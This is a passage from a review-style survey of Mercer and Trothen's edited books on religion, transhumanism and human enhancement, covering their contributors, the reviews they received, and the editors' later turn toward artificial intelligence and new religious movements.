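Hopkins's chapter on the "salvation paradox" discusses a problem that even people who want to become posthuman face. The posthuman who enjoys the long life must still be them. Weir, in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, examines the same problem using the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the intuitive view, whether a future being is you is a further fact, beyond any facts about bodies and memories. On the other view, there is no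 further fact, only more or less continuity. Weir argues that the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if the intuitive view is correct.

Supporters of mind uploading tend to assume that preserving the right pattern of information is enough to preserve a person, but then two copies of the same mind would have an equal claim to be the original. Tirosh-Samuelson told Peters that being "me" requires a body, so a mind in a computer would be a representation of her that might outlast her and mean something to a few people.

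Contributors also differ over whether religion and transhumanism compete to offer the same thing. Donald Braxton's chapter asks whether believers will find transhumanism uncanny. In a 2021 article that Peters quotes, Braxton described the transhumanist position that science can keep almost all of religion's promises better than religion can, and that salvation, if it comes, will come through further human evolution. Tirosh-Samuelson told Peters that, from the rabbinic perspective, humanity's future depends on its relationship with God.

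Some religions draw the line between human and divine differently than she does. In her 2012 article she describes Mormons as the religious group most favourable to transhumanism, because they believe that humans can progress eternally and become like God. She also agrees with James Hughes that Buddhism and Shinto are more open to it than Christianity is. As an example, she cites the scholar Robert Geraci, who found that Shinto priests consecrated robots in the early years of Japan's robotics industry. Geraci also connects Japanese engineers' fondness for giving robots human form with a spirituality that does not separate mind from body. So a religion can welcome the machines without sharing the wish to leave the body behind, which is easy to miss in a debate mostly between Christians and Western transhumanists.

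Trothen's chapter is about elite sport, where the same questions arise closer to the present. If athletes and spectators find something spiritual in a body straining against its limits, enhancement might destroy that experience, or it might only move the limits, as better training and equipment have already done.

The contributors disagree mainly over whether human limits are part of what makes a human life good or only conditions people have had to live under so far. Green and Tirosh-Samuelson both reject transhumanism, but they disagree about this. Green would ask what the nature of a healthy 500-year-old now requires, while Tirosh-Samuelson would say that someone who no longer expected to die had lost a reason for living well.

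## How the book was received and what its editors did next, 2014 to 2026

The praise in circulation for the 2014 book comes from endorsers, whom publishers usually ask for comments before publication to help sell a book. Queen's University named five in its announcement: Gerald McKenny, James J. Hughes, Robert Song, Ted Peters and James A. Herrick. Peters praised the book's comprehensiveness. Herrick called the essays a map of "a new field of study" and predicted that every thinking person would need to know the subject within a decade or two.

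Endorsers can be well informed, but they aren't expected to list a book's faults. Peters's comment is a little more persuasive than most because Mercer thought Peters was too wary of transhumanism and said so in print a few months later. But Peters was praising the book's coverage, and a comprehensive collection can still contain weak arguments.

A search found no independent reviews of the book. Some may exist, since a collection of 24 chapters by different authors is awkward to review and a reviewer might have covered it alongside other books. Ware's four-page review essay "Meanings and Transformations of Humanity in Theology, Philosophy, and Science" (*Religious Studies Review*, 2018) may be one. The library record lists transhumanism and transcendence among the essay's subjects but does not name the books reviewed, so it is unconfirmed whether Ware covered Mercer and Trothen's.

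In 2024, Daniel Crouch disputed Green's chapter at length, which is the clearest evidence that scholars have used the book. Scholars often use individual chapters of an edited collection, and his response shows the influence of this one but is little evidence about the other 23.

Herrick's image of a map suggests another test of the book: whether newcomers start from it. One work that might is *Humanity 2.0* (2025), a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian organisation for Christianity and science. In the introduction, Paul Sheehan relies mainly on transhumanists to describe their movement, adapting a definition from Bostrom and taking much of the history from Max More. The contributors did, however, consult people from the academic discussion, and they thank Peters for his advice.

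Copies and catalogue entries for the book are easier to find than citations of it. East Carolina University's library holds the book, and the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity includes it in a bibliography with the publisher's description. These entries show that the book is available, but not that anyone has read it.

### Moral enhancement and a Mormon contributor

Trothen and Mercer's next collection was *Religion and Human Enhancement* (2017), which Palgrave Macmillan published in a series that Mercer co-edits. At least eight of its contributors, not counting the editors, had written for the 2014 book. The main new subject, which had its own section, was moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to make people behave more morally.

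Mercer described that section's disagreements in an article for the International Society for Science and Religion. Celia Deane-Drummond called moral bioenhancement a myth and a watered-down secular imitation of what Christians mean by human flourishing. Hughes, writing with Amanda Sebastienne Grant from a Buddhist perspective, was much more favourable. He wanted to distinguish technologies that only give pleasure from those that support virtue and authentic spiritual experience.

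The philosopher Julian Savulescu endorsed the collection, even though Trothen's own chapter was a feminist criticism of him and Ingmar Persson, who both support moral bioenhancement. She argued that enhancing altruism is controversial because people already expect more empathy and self-sacrifice from the marginalised than from the privileged. A drug that made people readier to put others first might improve a selfish manager, but a woman already caring for three relatives might find it even harder to refuse to care for a fourth.

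James Helmer argued that these technologies might increase a person's autonomy and so improve moral performance. Kollar, who reviewed the collection for Catholic Books Review, emphasised that Helmer and Todd Daly both consider chemical or genetic changes insufficient for moral goodness. For many Christians, becoming good is ultimately the work of the Holy Spirit and also requires free self-reflection. Helmer's two claims are compatible, since a drug that calmed a violent temper could remove an obstacle to good choices without making those choices for the person.

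Kollar's review is independent but warrants some caution. He counts nine chapters, while the publisher lists 19. He also says the contributors agree that humanity needs to hasten its evolution, which is hard to reconcile with Deane-Drummond's chapter or with the "negative critiques" he mentions at the end. His main suggestion is that future discussions include science fiction writers such as Iain M. Banks, who have already imagined the societies that posthumans might build.

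The religious range was somewhat wider than in 2014. The authors now included Lincoln Cannon, founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Kollar lists Protestant, Catholic, Buddhist, Mormon and Jewish thinkers, but no Muslims or Hindus. Mercer wanted more Asian scholars, scholars of disability and people of colour to take part. He reported some progress in the participation of women, who had made up about 5 percent of the audience at the Academy group's early sessions and about 30 percent nearly a decade later. Women wrote 30 percent of the chapters in the 2017 book.

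Mercer's chapter discussed mind uploading, which he thought would probably lead to superintelligence, or machine intelligence greater than a human's. He called for a "Super AI Theology" to deal with the consequences. As in his 2015 article, he argued that uploading need not conflict with the importance that the Bible and Christian theology give to the body.

### The textbook and its reviewers

The editors' textbook, *Religion and the Technological Future* (2021), seems to have attracted far more reviews than either collection, with at least ten appearing between 2021 and 2025. The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective published an early response in August 2021, and Theology and Science, a journal Peters co-edits, published a review in 2025. Although it is a textbook, it also won a prize from the International Society for Science and Religion in the category of books for a professional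 audience.

None of this is evidence about the 2014 book, and some of the praise for the textbook should be read with the same caution. Springer's page for the textbook puts extracts from reviews and many endorsements together under the heading "Reviews". Five of the endorsers, including Tirosh-Samuelson and DeBaets, had contributed to the 2014 collection, as had Cole-Turner, who wrote the textbook's foreword.

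Reviewers disagreed about the authors' attitude to technology, which is a reasonable result for a textbook that Springer advertises as showing no bias for or against enhancement. Beth Singler found a healthy scepticism in it, while Melanie Dzugan thought its tone was optimistic and a useful corrective for readers inclined to think enhancement evil or exaggerated. David Winyard got the impression that progress would bring an oppressive loss of control.

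Dzugan, a doctoral candidate at Fuller Theological Seminary, wrote her review for Reading Religion in January 2024. Mercer and Trothen divide the major religions into monotheistic and karmic ones, but deal most fully with Christianity. Dzugan and Lemke, of New Orleans Baptist Theological Seminary, both attribute this to Christians' dominance of the field. That is a fair explanation for a survey of existing work, but a less complete defence of Mercer and Trothen, who had been commissioning and editing a good part of that work for years.

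The authors said they wanted only to pick out a few religious themes useful for thinking about enhancement. Dzugan accepted that a textbook has to be selective, but she found the social and political side of religion missing. She noted, for example, that the authors set out the beliefs of the Mormon Transhumanist Association without explaining how the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints regards it, and quote Hughes without explaining how his Buddhism affects his transhumanism. She also worried that phrases such as "if religions survive" would confirm some students' assumption that religion is outdated and mostly a set of beliefs.

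One passage she quotes does show belief affecting politics. Campaigners for longer life used to talk freely about "immortality", but some believers resisted the idea of getting it from technology instead of from God. Because the campaigners needed public support for research, they began to speak in more measured terms.

Winyard (2022), who teaches engineering at Grace College and Seminary in Indiana, was much harsher in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*. He began with Mercer and Trothen's claim that the world's religions will end or thrive depending on how they respond to enhancement. He argued that a Christian who believes the Holy Spirit works through the church has no reason to expect technology to end Christianity. Mercer and Trothen were writing about religions as human institutions, which can lose their members, so this is partly a disagreement about what "religion" covers.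 Winyard recognised this and concluded that the textbook might interest religion scholars but would "leave true believers cold". Lemke is a counterexample, since he called it a crucially important book that every thinking Christian should read.

Winyard's other criticisms do not depend on his faith. He calculated that the authors describe the major religions in only 18 pages, and he called the descriptions caricatures. Dzugan also thought the descriptions were thin, but she wanted more about institutions and practices. Winyard wanted more about doctrine, and thought the authors should have worked out the criteria by which believers in each tradition would judge a new technology.

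He also attacked their habit of placing believers on a scale from conservative to liberal. In his view, this amounts to saying that some people resist enhancement because their convictions make them resist it. If "conservative" just means "reluctant to change", he is right that the scale explains nothing. But he also objects that conservatives have sometimes led great changes to preserve what they valued more, and historical examples can't refute a tautology. He is better read as arguing that the scale is a testable but unreliable predictor of who will resist enhancement. A conservative couple who believe strongly in having children, for example, might accept a fertility technology sooner than their liberal neighbours would.

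Finally, Winyard pointed out that people adapted to nuclear weapons and asked why they would not adapt to new technology too. Mercer and Trothen could accept this, since they were asking religions to start adapting. A search found no reply from either of them. Their summary of their next book uses the same scale, from conservatives who see enhancement as an assault on God's sovereignty to liberals who see it as a possible means of healing and justice.

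### Believers who are transhumanists

In March 2022 Rowman & Littlefield published *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, a collection edited by Gouw, Green and Peters. According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's list of contributors, six of the 25 authors had also written for the 2014 book: Cole-Turner, Deane-Drummond, Green, Kim, Thweatt and Tirosh-Samuelson.

The later book had a different plan from the 2014 one. The editors wanted first-hand testimony from believers who find value in transhumanism, along with criticism of both religious and secular transhumanism. Contributors included Cannon, Hughes, and Micah Redding, who founded the Christian Transhumanist Association. Sandberg, the main transhumanist voice in the 2014 book, had not represented a religion.

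Neither Mercer nor Trothen contributed to the collection, but Mercer (2023) reviewed it. The same few people often appear in this literature as authors, editors, endorsers and reviewers of one another's books. This is normal in a small field, but it makes criticism from people like Winyard, who had no part in the earlier collections, more valuable than its tone might suggest.

### From enhancement to artificial intelligence

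In the 2014 book, artificial intelligence was one technology among several. Praeger's description did not mention it, and defined transhumanism as the use of "emerging technologies to change human traits". The title of the 2021 textbook did include artificial intelligence, but only one of the eleven chapters was on superintelligence, which was grouped with cryonics and mind uploading among the extreme possibilities. In 2022 Trothen and Mercer edited *Ethics Religion and Spiritual Health*, a collection on artificial intelligence and other enhancement technologies. In it, Peters asked whether superintelligence would lead to spiritual enhancement, and Moira McQueen asked whether artificial intelligence could spark religious conversion.

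Trothen was still co-chairing the Academy's transhumanism group in 2017, but by 2021 she was co-chairing its seminar on artificial intelligence, which later became a unit.

Trothen's latest book, *Understanding Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (Reed and Trothen 2026), hardly discusses enhancement. It covers chatbot "friends", assistive technology for older people, military drones, art, teaching and whether a machine could be conscious. No chapter title mentions transhumanism or enhancement, though the chapter on sport returns to the subject Trothen wrote about in 2014. Her co-author, Randall Reed, a professor of religious studies at Appalachian State University, had endorsed the 2021 textbook. Mercer and Peters endorsed the new book.

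Reed and Trothen propose a "Model of the Special" to describe the meanings people give to artificial intelligence, from the mundane to the "Sacred and Demonic". It draws on the idea that people set some things apart from the ordinary without necessarily calling them religious. One person may use a chatbot to write invoices, while another confides in it every night and would grieve if the company shut it down. With this model, Reed and Trothen can study the second person's attachment without first deciding whether it is a religion.

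Routledge has published Reed and Trothen's book with a 2026 copyright date. One catalogue dates it to 2025, with publication expected that September. The university library in Tübingen has a copy.

### A faith without an organisation

Mercer and Trothen are writing a book together. In a summary of it, *"New" New Religious Movements*, they argue that transhumanism is a kind of faith, by which they mean an orientation of "trust, hope, and ultimate concern". They say it probably does not qualify, at least for now, as an organised new religious movement.

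They see largely the same resemblances to such movements that Tirosh-Samuelson listed in 2012, such as influential leaders, revered texts and a story about human destiny. They also think the movement's practices work like rituals for at least some participants.

However, transhumanists side with mainstream science, which many classic new religious movements oppose. Transhumanists organise through conferences, think tanks and online networks rather than communes or strict hierarchies. They have no firm boundary between members and outsiders, and no central charismatic authority like those in the Unification Church or the People's Temple. Tirosh-Samuelson proposes Ray Kurzweil as a charismatic leader. He may be one for people waiting for the singularity, but someone can be a transhumanist and ignore him completely.

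But Mercer and Trothen also think new religious movements are changing. Recent groups often exist mainly online, have no single leader and do not gather in one place. If scholars accept those groups as new religious movements, then having no leader or commune is a poor reason for excluding transhumanism. Its lack of unity and clear boundaries is a better reason. A secular researcher who wants to slow ageing and a member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association may both be transhumanists, yet they do not belong to one religious body in any useful sense.

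The editors therefore apply the label to particular groups within or around the movement. One of their examples is the Turing Church, which *Blessed by the algorithm* describes as a transhumanist movement that grew out of online conversations. Its leading members hope people will find gods among the stars, build gods through artificial intelligence and eventually resurrect the dead. A stranger example is the Church of Molt, or Crustafarianism, a church for artificial intelligence systems rather than humans.

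Mercer and Trothen describe five possible futures:

1. Some transhumanists form identifiable new religious movements, with doctrines about human destiny and rituals of belonging. The Church of Perpetual Life already combines life extension with religious language and practice.
2. Existing religions absorb transhumanist ideas and tools. Believers use artificial intelligence in pastoral care and mission, and reinterpret doctrines such as the resurrection with life extension or uploading in mind.
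3. A vaguer faith in technology spreads through companies, politics and popular culture, without anyone calling it religious. The editors use the idea of the "Special" here, which Reed and Trothen developed from the work of the religion scholar Ann Taves.
4. Enhanced humans or artificial intelligence systems create religions of their own.
5. Several of these things happen at once, in different mixtures in different places.

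The last of these is a claim about the other four, and probably the safest. The editors say they want to help readers recognise such patterns, not predict which will prevail, but the list excludes very little. It hardly covers the possibility that transhumanism will fade as a movement because medicine and software companies deliver the parts people want. The editors mention that transhumanism may stay an elite and largely secular discourse in some regions, but they don't list that as a separate future.

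The adoption of new tools by existing religions has the most evidence behind it. The editors can point to chatbots such as BibleGPT and QuranGPT that interpret religious teaching, and organised groups of Christian and Mormon transhumanists. There is much less evidence for religions made by machines. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of scripture, so producing a creed does not show that a program believes anything. Mercer and Trothen do not assume that machines will become conscious, but they think the possibility already matters because people are organising their lives and institutions around it.

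The editors now include artificial intelligence in their definition of transhumanism. They describe the movement as pursuing "advanced AI and AI-driven technologies", and count genetic and tissue engineering as AI-driven. This definition is too narrow, though it fits the recent interests of many transhumanists. Someone who hopes to reach 150 with the help of a drug is a transhumanist whether or not AI helped discover it. The definition is also too broad in practice, because it includes religious chatbots, which may change how people pray or seek advice without enhancing anyone.

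The editors still raise the concern about justice that appeared in Praeger's description of the 2014 book. They warn that enhancement could deepen inequalities of race, class, disability, gender and geography, and that corporations, armies and governments are investing for their own reasons. They think religions can help counter these problems because they are committed to the worth of every person and have experience caring for the vulnerable. They also want religious communities to help develop the technology responsibly, and think religion and transhumanism are already "remaking each other".

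That phrase is close to the subtitle of Mercer and Trothen's planned book, tentatively titled *Transhumanism and Faith: Religion and Technology Remaking Each Other*. They have a contract for it with Cambridge University Press, but a search found no publisher's page or publication date.
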